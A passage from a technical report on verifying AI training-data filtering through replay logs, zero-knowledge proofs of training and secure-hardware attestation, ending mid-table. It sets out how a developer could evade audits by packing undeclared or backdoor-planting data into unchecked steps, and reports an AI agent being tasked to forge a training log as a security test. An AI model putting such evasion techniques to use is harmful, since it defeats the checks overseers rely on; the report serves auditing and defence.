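In Liu and Sharma's scheme, a verifier can check whether a document stayed out of training only with access to the training data, which few frontier developers would allow. A verifier with that access could also compute rolling hashes for the whole filtered corpus and check that the logged batches contain nothing else, though runs of tokens that straddle two documents would need separate treatment. This check would connect the log to the corpus audit, and a developer who used undeclared data would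 have to lie about the contents of a batch, which replay would expose.

### What it costs and what it trusts

Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2.02 billion parameters. With 1% of steps replayed, the largest model took at most 1.19 times as long to train and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. They measured this over 100 million tokens on two Nvidia H100 processors, so the results are weak evidence of the overhead in a run with thousands of processors and trillions of tokens.

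They also added, removed and swapped training text. With a 1% replay rate, the system detected nearly every attack that used at least as much text as earlier studies suggest is needed to poison a model. As expected, the memorisation tests of Choi and colleagues did not reliably identify added text.

All of this relies on the measuring program, which holds the signing keys and runs on a machine the developer controls. Liu and Sharma assume in their proofs that cryptography guarantees the program runs as intended, but the practical version relies on scrambling it instead.

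They gave the software to an AI agent running Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and told it to forge a valid log for a model trained on undeclared data. The agent had not succeeded after eight hours. They acknowledge that this was not a professional security audit, and a developer with a large contract at stake could spend months on the problem. Stronger versions might run the measuring program in secure hardware or use zero-knowledge proofs. One design combines these proofs with taps on the data centre's network.

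### How many steps to replay

Even with a perfectly trustworthy program, random replay can miss the steps that matter. Call a step bad if the logged batch does not account for the logged result. If the program replays each step with probability $q$, and always recognises a bad step when it replays one, the chance that $b$ bad steps all escape is

$$(1-q)^b$$

A verifier that replays 1% of training steps will miss all of 300 bad steps about 5% of the time. *SciCheck* uses a closely related formula for replaying segments of training, and the formula's predictions roughly matched the measured detection rates for fabricated segments in models of up to 500,000 parameters.

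Liu and Sharma's detection tests spread the altered text evenly over the run, which favours the verifier. In earlier experiments, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor. If each of these documents is in a different training step, replaying 1% of the steps has a 92% chance of catching at least one, but the chance falls to 1% if the developer puts all 250 in one step.

The same problem arises with much larger amounts of text. Suppose a developer has 40 million tokens of hazardous papers and each step processes 4 million tokens. The papers fit into ten steps, and at a replay rate of 1%, there is a 90% chance that none of the ten is replayed. For a 95% chance of replaying at least one, the replay rate $q$ must satisfy $(1-q)^{10} = 0.05$, which means replaying about 26% of all steps.

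| Bad steps | Chance that all escape at a 1% replay rate | Replay rate for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5% | 1% |
| 100 | 37% | 3% |
| 10 | 90% | 26% |
| 1 | 99% | 95% |

Steps of 4 million tokens are small by current standards. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* trained on up to 94.4 million tokens per step, so all 40 million undeclared tokens would fit into less than half of one step of that size. Its full run of 33 trillion tokens took at least 349,000 steps, and 26% of those is more than 90,000 steps to replay.

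A cheating developer who packs the hidden papers into one step does not have to follow the declared procedure within it. One ordinary update might teach the model little, but a developer who controls the training script could train on the papers for a thousand small updates between the first fingerprint and the second, then log the outcome as the result of one ordinary step. If the program did not replay that step, the log would not reveal the extra training, because hashes do not show how far the weights moved. Liu and Sharma do not report testing this attack.

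As a possible defence, the program could record how far the weights move in each step and always replay the steps with unusually large movements. The developer would then have to spread the hidden training over more steps, which would give random replays more chances to catch it. How many more steps this would require is an open question.

A verifier who only wants to deter cheating could accept a detection chance below 95%. Replaying about 4% of the steps gives a one-in-three chance of catching at least one of ten bad steps. If the developer can fit all the undeclared data into one step, the same chance requires replaying a third of the run.

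## Can zero-knowledge proofs cover a whole training run?

Replaying random steps can expose undeclared data only in the steps the verifier checks. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle cover every step. The developer would commit to the filtered corpus, the starting weights and the final weights, then prove that training on that corpus alone turned the starting weights into the final ones, which would establish the third link. The verifier could check the proof in about a second without seeing the corpus or the weights. But producing the proof takes far more computation than training, and researchers have so far done it only for small models and limited kinds of fine-tuning.

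### Turning a training step into equations

To prove a computation, the developer first writes it as a list of equations, called constraints, that hold only if every operation was correct. Take a model with a single weight $w$, which predicts $wx$ for an input $x$ whose true answer is $y$. With a learning rate of ¼, one training step becomes

$$a = wx, \quad b = a - y, \quad c = bx, \quad 4w' = 4w - c$$

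If $w=3$, $x=2$ and $y=4$, the model predicts 6, so the error $b$ is 2. Then $c$ is 4 and the new weight $w'$ is 2, which predicts 4 exactly. The developer keeps all these numbers secret and proves that they satisfy the equations and match the commitments. If the developer had also trained on a second, undeclared example, the final weight would almost always differ from 2, so no solution to the equations would match the commitments.

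The numbers come from a finite field, which consists of the whole numbers from 0 to $p-1$ for some prime $p$. Every result is replaced by its remainder after division by $p$, so with $p=17$, $9+12=4$ and $5\times7=1$. This arithmetic is exact, so the order of additions makes no difference. Real systems use much larger primes. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a system for proving fine-tuning, uses one of about $2^{254}$.

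Each training step of a large model involves trillions of constraints, so the verifier has to check them all at once. Proof systems do this by encoding the values as a polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree $d$ agree at no more than $d$ points. If the developer alters one value, the polynomial changes, and comparing the polynomials at one random point among $2^{254}$ will almost certainly expose the difference. The developer therefore commits to the polynomials before receiving the random points, then proves the polynomials' values at those points.

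### Matrix products are cheap to check

Most of the work in training consists of multiplying matrices. Recomputing the product $C$ of two matrices $A$ and $B$ with $n$ rows and columns takes about $n^3$ multiplications. Freivalds' algorithm avoids this by picking a random vector $r$ and checking whether

$$A(Br) = Cr$$

This check takes three matrix-vector multiplications, or about $3n^2$ multiplications of numbers. If any entry of $C$ is wrong, the two sides still agree with probability at most $1/p$. For matrices with 16,384 rows and columns, the check takes over 5,000 times less work than recomputing the product.

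Liao and colleagues use a related method called sumcheck, which lets the verifier avoid reading the matrices. Every entry of $C$ is a sum of products, so the developer can express the correctness of the whole matrix as a claim about one very large sum. In each round, the developer sends a small polynomial and the verifier replies with a random number, which reduces the claim to one about a sum with half as many terms. For matrices of the size above, 42 rounds are enough. At the end, the verifier needs the value of each matrix's polynomial at only one random point.

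### Rounding, softmax and long runs are expensive

Processors round after nearly every operation, but finite-field arithmetic has no rounding. Most proof systems therefore replace floating-point numbers with fixed-point ones, which are whole numbers with an agreed scale. With a scale of 1,000, the numbers 1.234 and 1.111 become 1,234 and 1,111. Their product is 1,370,974, which is then divided by 1,000 and rounded to 1,371. The developer must also prove that the rounding error is no more than half a unit, since it could otherwise claim any result. These range checks add constraints for every rounded number.

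Softmax, which turns a model's scores into probabilities, uses exponentials. Field arithmetic has only addition and multiplication, so the developer proves that each input and output appear together in a public lookup table. One table for all possible inputs would be enormous, so Liao and colleagues split each input into five pieces and use a table of 65,536 entries for each. The same trick works in decimal. Since

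$$e^{-234} = e^{-200} \times e^{-30} \times e^{-4}$$

three tables of ten entries can replace one table of 1,000.

Training also repeats this work many times. Each step includes a forward pass through every layer, a backward pass that computes the gradients, and an update to the weights. The developer has to commit to the intermediate values and prove all three parts, then start again from the new weights. Recursion, in which each proof also confirms that the previous one was valid, keeps the final proof short, but the developer still has to prove every step.

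### What researchers have proved so far

In 2023, cryptographers proved the training of a logistic regression model, a simple statistical classifier, on 262,144 records. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a June 2026 paper by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, reports that another early system handled image networks with tens of millions of parameters. The paper proposes a design for much larger models.

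*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, the closest match to what a filtering claim needs. Kaizen proves that a committed model came from gradient descent on a committed dataset, with every step linked to the one before. In a test on VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million parameters, proving one step on a batch of 16 images took 22 minutes, so a single pass through 50,000 images would take about 48 days. DeepSeek-V4's larger model has 160,000 times as many parameters as VGG-11. The proof is 1.36 megabytes however long the run, and checking it takes about a tenth of a second.

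Later systems handle language models by proving only LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a pair of narrow matrices alongside each chosen weight matrix. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million weights, while a rank-8 LoRA pair for it has only 65,536.

Liao and colleagues proved LoRA fine-tuning steps on models with up to 13 billion parameters, using one Nvidia A100 processor. For OPT-13B, an open model from Meta, one step on a single training example took 249 seconds to prove. Computing the commitments took another 554 seconds, for a total of more than 13 minutes. At that speed, proving a fine-tuning run on 10,000 examples, one at a time, would take about three months.

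*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step and combines the proofs of a whole run into one. But the paper doesn't name the fine-tuned model or give its size, so readers can't tell whether the system is faster or the model was just smaller. The system's fixed-point arithmetic raised the model's perplexity by 2 to 3%, which means it predicted text slightly less well.

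| | What was trained | Time to prove one step | Size | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | All weights of a 10-million-parameter image classifier | 22 minutes | 1.36 MB for the whole run | 0.1 seconds |
| Liao and colleagues | LoRA matrices in a 13-billion-parameter language model | 4 minutes, plus 9 for commitments | 233 MB of commitments | 3.7 seconds per step |
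| Akgül and colleagues | LoRA matrices in a language model of unstated size | 17 to 31 seconds | 4 to 6 MB for the whole run | 0.2 seconds |

A proof of fine-tuning could help with the fourth link by showing that a developer did not train the filtered model further on virology papers before deploying it. But the proof doesn't cover how the original weights were produced. Those come from pretraining, where the filter matters most. Pretraining also updates every weight, so a proof of it would not benefit from the reduction in computation that LoRA provides.

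Akgül and colleagues can also prove that no more than a given share of the training examples came from a labelled category, such as medical text. Setting that share to zero for hazardous biology would amount to a filter. But the proof relies on labels that the developer attached to the documents beforehand, so a mislabelled virology paper would pass.

### Proofs that skip the training steps

Some researchers try to avoid proving every training step. In *ZKPROV*, Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025) imagine a hospital whose staff want to know that a model's answers come from approved patient records. An authority signs the dataset, and the developer proves in zero knowledge that the model is bound to it. Namazi and colleagues report that producing a proof takes less than a second.

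They describe the result as a statistical guarantee that the model could not have reached its state without exposure to the claimed data. Even if that holds, it is evidence that the developer used the signed, approved dataset, but a filtering claim requires evidence that the developer used nothing else. A developer could add a few thousand hazardous papers to that dataset and still meet this guarantee. Without a proof of each training step, the guarantee does not account for whatever else changed the weights.

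Kaizen shows that training used a committed dataset, but the developer chooses that dataset. If an auditor inspected the filtered corpus and signed its Merkle root, a step-by-step proof tied to that signature would show that the model was trained on the corpus the auditor inspected.

*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) also avoids proving the whole training process. As the title suggests, it relies on how close the finished model is to an optimum. This seems best suited to simple models that have one best set of weights for a given dataset. Fang and colleagues found that training runs of a neural network end at many different weights, so a network's closeness to an optimum would be much weaker evidence of which documents the developer used.

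### Sampling the real computation

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose an approach to pretraining frontier models that needs less computation for the proofs. The developer would commit to intermediate results throughout the run but prove only a random sample of them. The proofs would cover the floating-point arithmetic the processors carried out, whereas earlier systems prove a fixed-point version. Nobody has built the full system, and its designers estimate that a usable prototype would take about three years.

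Before training, the developer publishes a single hash of three things:

$$h = H\big(H(\text{specification}) \,\|\, \text{root}(\text{corpus}) \,\|\, \text{root}(W_0)\big)$$

Here $W_0$ is the set of starting weights. The specification, which stays private, describes a complete training step, including each operation, the rounding rules, the order of additions and the seed that determines which documents go into each batch.

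During training, the developer's processors compute Merkle roots for six sets of numbers in each layer at every step, including the layer's input and output. For a model the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, this means hashing about 35 gigabytes per step. The roots go into a public chain, and the auditor signs the end of the chain before revealing which parts the developer must prove.

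On their own, these roots could describe a run that never took place. The auditor therefore installs network taps, which are devices that copy and hash the traffic between servers. A large model is spread over thousands of processors that exchange results at every step, and the hashes of this traffic must match the developer's records. Comparing them is hard because the software that moves numbers between servers has no stable public format for arranging them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways for states to check each other's AI activities, also lists analyzing such traffic as an open research problem.

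When the auditor selects a step, the developer reloads the stored weights, repeats the step on its own processors and passes the results to a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which is software that runs a program and produces a proof that it ran correctly. The program checks that the results match the published roots, then recomputes a random sample of entries from each matrix product.

The system recomputes entries because Freivalds' algorithm does not work for floating-point numbers. The two sides of the check add numbers in different orders and round differently, so even a correct product would fail. The designers estimate that proving a single floating-point multiplication and addition takes about 90 constraints.

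Proving only a random sample of entries makes up for this. One of the smaller matrix products in the 405-billion-parameter model has 33.6 million entries for a sequence of 2,048 tokens, and each entry is a sum of 16,384 products. Proving all the entries would take about 49 trillion constraints, or 14 hours on 1,024 processors at the speed the designers assume. Proving 4,605 random entries would take about seven seconds. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance that the sample misses all of them is at most $0.99^{4605}$, or about 1 in $10^{20}$.

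### The three proofs

The developer produces a *genesis proof* once, at the start. After the developer publishes the hash, the auditor picks random documents from the committed corpus, and the developer proves that it ran one full training step on them, starting from the committed weights. This order prevents the developer from preparing the step in advance. The proof shows that the specification describes a training procedure that runs on the developer's machines.

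*Step proofs* check parts of the run that the auditor selects. The smallest covers a single operation, such as one matrix product, and should take about 20 seconds on 1,024 processors and cost $12. A proof of a full step, covering the forward and backward passes through all 126 layers, should take seven hours and cost $14,000. In one example, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues combine 10,000 single-operation checks with 500 checks of one pass through a layer, 100 checks of six layers in a row and ten full steps. Together these would cost about $326,000, or about 0.33% of a $100 million training budget.

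The last kind of proof covers a claim that has to stay true throughout the run. If the developer promises to stay within a computation limit, each step proof adds that step's computation to a running total and checks that the total is still within the limit. The developer could also promise that a public classifier would flag no more than a certain share of the corpus, and prove this from a random sample of documents. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that promises about data content need more sampling than promises about computation, because cheating on a computation limit leaves more obvious signs.

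### Two very different cost estimates

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite Baker and colleagues for an estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. They estimate that their own design would add 2 to 10% to the developer's cost.

| Part of the cost | Share of training cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making training exactly repeatable | 1.6 to 8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight processors |
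| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5 to 1.5% | Estimate that assumes further optimisation |
| Storing weights | Under 0.1% | Estimate |
| Producing the sampled proofs | About 0.3% | Estimate that assumes a proving speed |

The two estimates conflict less than they seem to, because nearly all of this design's saving comes from leaving most of the run unproved. By the designers' estimate, checking every multiplication in a step would cost roughly 100,000 times as much as checking the sample. A $14,000 proof would then cost $1.4 billion, for a step that costs about $1,000 to train if the $100 million run has 100,000 steps. Even under this design, a complete proof would therefore cost more than a million times as much as the training itself.

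The $14,000 figure also looks too low for a real training step because it assumes a batch of 2,048 tokens, while frontier developers train on millions of tokens per step. Each entry in a weight's gradient is a sum over every token in the batch, so proving one entry takes longer as the batch grows. At 4 million tokens, the same arithmetic gives more than 50 times as many constraints. Ten full-step proofs would then cost about $8 million instead of $140,000, unless the auditor checked only the part of the batch that one group of machines handled.

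The amount of storage needed also depends on how long the auditor can wait. One copy of the weights takes about 810 gigabytes, so keeping the last 100 steps takes 81 terabytes, which a large data centre can easily spare. Keeping all 100,000 would take 81 petabytes. If the developer keeps only recent steps, the auditor has to choose its samples during the run, before the developer deletes the weights. To let the auditor choose later without storing every step, the developer has to save occasional checkpoints and rebuild the steps in between.

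### What sampling would miss

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate how many training inputs the auditor has to open to find undeclared data. If the developer trained on $\alpha$ times as much data as it declared, spread evenly over the run, the chance that $Q$ random openings find some of it is

$$1 - \alpha^{-Q}$$

If a developer trains on ten times the declared data, opening two training inputs at random gives a 99% chance of finding undeclared data. With 10% extra data, the same chance requires 49 openings. For the developer who puts 4,400 removed papers back into the annealing data, it requires about 90,000. Opening an input takes little work, so even this might be practical. But the developer could commit to the declared documents as inputs while training on others, and only a proof of the training calculation would expose that.

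As with random replay, the developer can also put the papers into a few steps that the auditor is unlikely to check. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that a single well-chosen bad step would probably go undetected. Proving every step would fix this, but they don't consider that version ready to use.

The network taps help against one attack on replay, in which the developer logs a thousand small updates as one step. For a large model, the servers would have to exchange results for each update, and the auditor could count the exchanges. However, the taps cannot record traffic between processors inside the same server.

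The starting weights are another weak point, because the developer commits to them but does not have to prove that they are random rather than the product of secret training. Deriving the random seed from the dataset, as Choi and colleagues do, would close this gap. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list proof of the weights' origin as something to add later.

Honest developers could fail the test too. Processors occasionally make undetected errors, such as flipping a single bit. The designers estimate that a run on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B would contain between 100 and 1,000 such errors. If they are scattered over 100,000 steps, an auditor who checks 1,000 steps should expect to find one to ten. A developer who repeats an affected step would get different results from the ones it committed to, and could not prove the step. If the auditor excuses failures blamed on hardware faults, a dishonest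 developer can claim a hardware fault too.

### Models and training methods not yet covered

The design covers only dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts, which route each token to a few of many smaller sub-networks. This routing is computed during the run, so the developer would also have to commit to the results and prove that they were computed correctly. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave open how much computation this would add.

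Reinforcement learning is harder to prove because the model produces its own training text. The developer would have to prove that each piece of text came from the committed model with a committed random seed, and that the declared rule or reward model scored it. A reward model's training would also need a proof. The designers suggest starting with mathematics and coding tasks, where a fixed program can score the answers.

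They also assume that the auditor can tap every link between servers, which becomes difficult when one run spans several data centres and different organisations control the connections.

The riskiest part is proving backpropagation, the method that computes gradients. Kaizen produced a zero-knowledge proof of it in 2024 for a network with 10 million parameters, so Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues are too broad when they write at one point that nobody has demonstrated one with at least a million. Elsewhere they claim only that nobody has done it for a full language model in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. That is consistent with the other results here, since Kaizen's network classified images and Liao and colleagues updated only LoRA matrices. The designers say they would have to rework the whole protocol if such a proof turned out to be infeasible.

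### What soundness rests on

These proofs are sound only if the developer cannot break certain cryptographic assumptions. Lucky guesses are not a realistic threat, because in a field of about $2^{254}$ elements, even a trillion chances to guess correctly add up to a probability of about 1 in $10^{64}$.

The commitments matter more, because a developer who could open the same commitment to two different values could swap documents or weights after the fact. Liao and colleagues use commitments whose security depends on the difficulty of the discrete logarithm problem, which a sufficiently large quantum computer could solve. Namazi and colleagues use commitments whose setup starts from a secret number. Anyone who kept a copy of that number could forge openings, so states that distrust each other would need to be sure that nobody kept one.

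Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues rely mainly on hash functions, which are less vulnerable to quantum computers. They use SHA-256 for network traffic and Poseidon for the developer's own records. Poseidon works directly in field arithmetic, so checking a path in a Merkle tree takes about 1,500 constraints, compared with about 150,000 for SHA-256. But Poseidon is newer and has been tested against attacks for less time. If someone found a way to produce two inputs with the same Poseidon hash, a developer could commit to one set of results and prove another. The designers could replace Poseidon with another hash that takes similarly little computation to prove.

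In the basic protocols, the verifier sends a random number, called a challenge, after each of the developer's commitments. To produce a proof that anyone can check later, the developer instead computes each challenge by hashing everything sent so far. Liao and colleagues and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues both use this technique, called the Fiat–Shamir method. Their security analyses also assume that the hash function behaves like an ideal source of random numbers. A real hash function is a fixed public program, so a proof of security in the ideal case does not guarantee security in practice.

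The method also lets a developer keep changing a commitment in private until the challenge is favourable, for example by changing the salts in a Merkle tree. That does not matter when each attempt has a 1 in $10^{64}$ chance of succeeding, but it would ruin an audit that checks 1% of the steps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore have the auditor determine which steps to check, using a secret seed that the auditor commits to before training and reveals only after signing the finished record.

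Finally, the constraints have to describe the computation completely. If a programmer forgets the range check on a rounded number, the developer could choose a false result that satisfies the remaining equations, and the verifier would accept the proof even though the cryptography worked as intended. In the 2026 design the checking program is public, so auditors can look for such mistakes before they rely on it.

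## How does secure hardware attest to filtering and training?

A processor can sign a statement of which program it ran and on which data. For a verifier who trusts the processor's maker, this statement can replace a zero-knowledge proof of the whole run, and it takes far less computation. The statement can cover every document and every training step, so a developer gains nothing by putting undeclared data in a few steps and hoping they go unchecked.

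Attesting to filtering and training requires a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that isolates a program from the machine's owner. On an ordinary server, an administrator could pause the filter, change its threshold in memory from 0.0105 to 0.5, and let it continue. A TEE encrypts the program's memory with keys that the owner's software never receives, and detects tampering. The owner can still stop the program or give it bad input, but can't secretly change how the program processes that input.

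Intel's first widely used TEE, SGX, isolated a single program. Its newer one, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), isolates a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). Intel calls each protected virtual machine a trust domain. Nvidia's H100 and later data-centre GPUs, the processors that do most of the computation in training, have a matching confidential mode, so a trust domain can use a GPU without exposing the data to the machine's owner.

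### Remote attestation, step by step

Remote attestation is how a TEE shows an outsider what it is running. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes it for a trust domain with an H100 attached.

1. *Launch.* The developer's software loads an image containing an operating system and the program for the job. Before the image starts, Intel's TDX module, a small piece of software that the processor protects, hashes it.
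2. *Connecting the GPU.* The trust domain and the GPU exchange keys and encrypt everything they send each other. The GPU signs a report on its own firmware and settings, including whether confidential mode is on, and the trust domain adds this report to its evidence. The evidence also covers the key exchange. Otherwise the developer could present a report from a genuine GPU while using a different one.
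3. *The job.* The program does its work and hashes what it reads and writes.
4. *The report.* The program passes on the name of the operation, a challenge (a value that shows the report is not an old one) and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. The processor combines these with the hashes of the image and the TDX module, and adds a checksum that only this processor can compute.
5. *The signature.* The developer's software carries the report to the quoting enclave, an Intel program running in its own TEE. The enclave checks the checksum to make sure that nobody altered the report on the way, then signs it. The signed report is called a quote.

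The verifier uses Intel's certificates to check the signature and compares the TDX module and the GPU's firmware with reference values from Intel and Nvidia. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest using a timestamp as the challenge, because many verifiers may want to check the same quote long after the job finishes.

Intel and Nvidia cannot tell the verifier what hash the image should have, because the developer wrote the program inside it. Someone the verifier trusts has to read the source code, build the image from it and compute the hash. This review matters as much as the hardware, because a malicious program could report the hash of one corpus and train on another, and the processor would still sign the report. The verifier could detect this only by finding that the image's hash differed from the reviewed version's.

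A program written in good faith can still have bugs, and attestation does not remove them. If the reviewed script copies files into the filtered corpus unscored whenever the classifier crashes, the quote will still be valid. The image's hash also describes the program only as it was at launch. Asokan's *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations* lists attacks on a running program as a limit of the method. For example, a developer who supplies the corpus could include a file designed to exploit a flaw in the program that reads it. More software in the image means more to review, and the trust domain in PAL\*M ran a full Ubuntu operating system.

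All of this assumes that the developer cannot break into the hardware, which usually sits in a building that the developer or its supplier controls. (The next section covers such attacks.)

### Filtering and training as two attested jobs

O'Brien and colleagues could have attested their filter and training run as two jobs.

The filtering job would take in the raw corpus, the word list, the classifier's weights and the threshold. It would run the filter on every document, then sign the hashes of these inputs together with the hash of the filtered corpus.

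The training job would accept only a corpus with that last hash. It would generate its starting weights from a declared seed, train the model, and sign the hashes of the corpus, the training settings, and the finished weights together.

The verifier would check both quotes and confirm that the filtered corpus has the same hash in each, without needing to see any of the documents. If someone had set the threshold to 0.5, the filtering job's quote would contain the wrong hash for the threshold. If another team had added a few million unfiltered academic papers to the annealing data, the training job would not have run.

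This also avoids much of the difficulty of proving a negative. The quotes tie one set of weights to one corpus, so the verifier does not have to account for the developer's other computers. If the developer had trained other models on virology papers, their weights would have different hashes.

For this to work, the training program must have no other source of data, such as a network connection or a library of papers hidden in the image. If training starts from an existing model, the quote has to include that model's hash, and that model needs its own quote. The same applies when the developer restarts a crashed run from a checkpoint. A run that lasts for months would therefore produce a chain of quotes, each recording the previous quote's final weights as its starting weights.

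These two jobs could establish the second and third links, and determine the hash of the weights for the fourth. They are weaker evidence for the first link, because the hardware hashes whatever raw corpus the developer supplies. A dated commitment, or a corpus collected by an outsider, would still help there.

### Earlier systems

Three earlier projects built parts of such a chain. *Laminator* (2024) was the first software framework for using TEEs to attest facts about machine-learning models and their data. Its prototype ran inside SGX and could attest, for example, that a model was trained on a particular dataset with a particular configuration. Asokan, who worked on both Laminator and PAL\*M, reports that attestation added at most 0.32% to training time. But the models were small classifiers, and the whole computation had to run inside the protected part of a CPU, without a GPU.

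AICert, the Future of Life Institute's 2024 proof of concept mentioned earlier, used security chips to tie a fine-tuned model to its training inputs.

*Atlas*, a project from Intel Labs (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), connects separate steps into a chain. Each step runs in a trust domain and produces a signed record that includes the hashes of its inputs' records. The records go into a public transparency log, which a verifier can use to trace a model back to its data and detect whether someone skipped or reordered steps. In preliminary tests that fine-tuned two small language models, this added less than 8% to training time. Atlas did not attest what happened on a GPU.

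Atlas also hashed each dataset as a whole file. Chantasantitam and colleagues point out that this is unsafe when a program reads records from the file later, because the machine's owner could change the file after it was hashed.

### Data that does not fit in protected memory

A language model's training corpus is hard to keep entirely in protected memory. The Pile, a public training corpus, exceeds 800 gigabytes, while the trust domain in PAL\*M had 128 gigabytes of memory. Training software usually leaves such a corpus on disk and loads records as needed. The developer controls the disk, so they could let the program hash the filtered corpus, then replace some files before training reads them.

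PAL\*M therefore hashes each record when the program reads it. But training usually reads records in random order, so if the program combined the hashes in sequence, as is usual, the same corpus would produce a different result each time.

The solution is a multiset hash, which depends on which records the program has read and how often, but not on the order. PAL\*M turns each record $b$ into a number $h(b)$ in a finite field and multiplies the numbers together. If $M_b$ is the number of times record $b$ appears in the collection $M$, then

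$$\text{MSH}(M) = \prod_b h(b)^{M_b}$$

Suppose the field has 17 elements and three records hash to 5, 7 and 11. The product of the hashes is 385, which leaves a remainder of 11 after division by 17. The program gets 11 regardless of the order in which it reads the records. If the developer replaces the third record with one that hashes to 3, the result is 3. The program has to store only one running product, however large the corpus is.

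In such a small field, a forger could easily find a replacement with the right hash. PAL\*M uses a 2,048-bit prime, which makes forging a match as hard as solving the discrete logarithm problem, which also protects the commitments of Liao and colleagues.

A developer could also leave the records unchanged but return them in an order it chose, which can affect what a model learns. PAL\*M prevents this by hashing each record together with its position in the corpus. If the program requests record 12 and the disk returns record 40, the program hashes the text of record 40 with the number 12, and the final product is wrong.

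The method works only if the program reads every record exactly once. For jobs that read part of a corpus, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest a Merkle tree instead. They also provide a separate job that reads a corpus once and signs both its ordinary hash and its multiset hash, producing what they call a proof of binding. Such a proof could also tie a multiset hash to a Merkle root, which would let a verifier connect a training job to the root that the developer published before training.

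### What PAL\*M attests, and how much time it adds

PAL\*M has a separate attestation for each type of job. For a dataset transformation, it signs the hashes of the dataset before and after. For training, it signs the hashes of the architecture, the training data, the settings, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and the finished model. For fine-tuning, it also signs the hash of the original model. Other attestations cover test scores and individual replies.

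The definition for transformations lists only the two datasets, so it would need a small addition to cover a safety filter. The filter's word list, classifier and threshold would have to be part of the measured image or count as further inputs. Chantasantitam and colleagues did not test such a filter.

They ran the system on one H100, training a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model and fine-tuning three newer models with up to 8 billion parameters. Producing the signatures took about a second per job, so most of the added time came from hashing. They report an overhead below 11% for common operations, calculated as a share of the total time, including attestation. The table instead uses their running times to give the increase over the same job without attestation.

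| Job | Data in protected memory | Data on disk |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing 1% of BookCorpus, a collection of novels | 0.4% | 60% |
| Training GPT-2 on all of BookCorpus | 0.01% | 6% |
| Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| Testing Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice questions | 3% | 13% |

A filter is a kind of preprocessing, but the 60% overhead probably overstates the problem for a filtering claim. The multiset hash takes about 2.5 milliseconds per record on one processor core, whatever the job. The overhead was high because the preprocessing in this test took only about 4 milliseconds per record. The hash adds proportionally less to training and fine-tuning, which do much more work on each record.

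The Deep Ignorance filter also does more work per document, using about 21 milliseconds of GPU time on each of the 499 million documents, or 2,900 GPU-hours in total. At 2.5 milliseconds per document, hashing the raw corpus would take about 350 core-hours, and hashing the filtered corpus nearly as much again. A 64-core server could do both in about 11 hours. Longer documents shouldn't add much time, because most of it goes into arithmetic with very large numbers. An elliptic-curve version of the hash took roughly half as long in one test. However, its running time depends on the data and could reveal something about it, so Chantasantitam and colleagues recommend it only for public datasets.

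Filtering is also easy to divide among GPUs because the filter scores each document separately. For example, 80 GPUs could each process a slice of the corpus in a separate job. Multiplying the slices' multiset hashes then gives the hash of the whole corpus. Training is harder to divide because the GPUs have to exchange results at every step. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave attested training on several machines to future work.

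They also used Tamarin, a program for checking security protocols, to prove that a developer could not forge a quote or swap a job's inputs unnoticed. The proof assumes that the hardware works as its makers describe and treats the trust domain and the GPU as a single trusted unit.

### What confidential training costs

The figures above exclude the overhead of confidential mode, because Chantasantitam and colleagues ran the comparison jobs inside a trust domain too. On a single GPU, confidential mode mainly slows data transfer between the processor and the GPU. With several GPUs, it also has to encrypt the data they send each other.

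Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, found that this could be very slow. They studied a common arrangement in which each GPU trains a copy of the model on different documents, and the GPUs then combine their gradients by passing pieces around a ring. With $n$ GPUs, one such exchange requires each GPU to carry out $4(n-1)$ encryptions and decryptions. If a training step includes $k$ exchanges, the total is

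$$4k(n-1)$$

GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, needed 142 exchanges per step, so each of the four GPUs had to encrypt or decrypt data 1,704 times per step. Encryption made training take 41.6 times as long for this model, and the average slowdown across six models was 8.68 times. Combining the gradients into fewer, larger messages reduced the slowdown for GPT-2 XL to about 3 times.

These results are probably too pessimistic for current hardware. Nvidia had not released the drivers for confidential training on several GPUs in one trust domain, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own encryption programs and ran them on the GPUs. On a single GPU, training times with these programs were within 16% of those on a real H100 in confidential mode, but the team had no real multi-GPU system to compare against. GPT-2 XL also trained on only one example per GPU at a time, which left little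 computation to offset the encryption.

Newer chips have much lower overhead in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, trained models on eight Nvidia B200 GPUs in one machine, with confidential mode on and then off. They work at Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company, so they have an interest in reporting low overhead.

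| Model and number format | Time per step, mode off | Time per step, mode on | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
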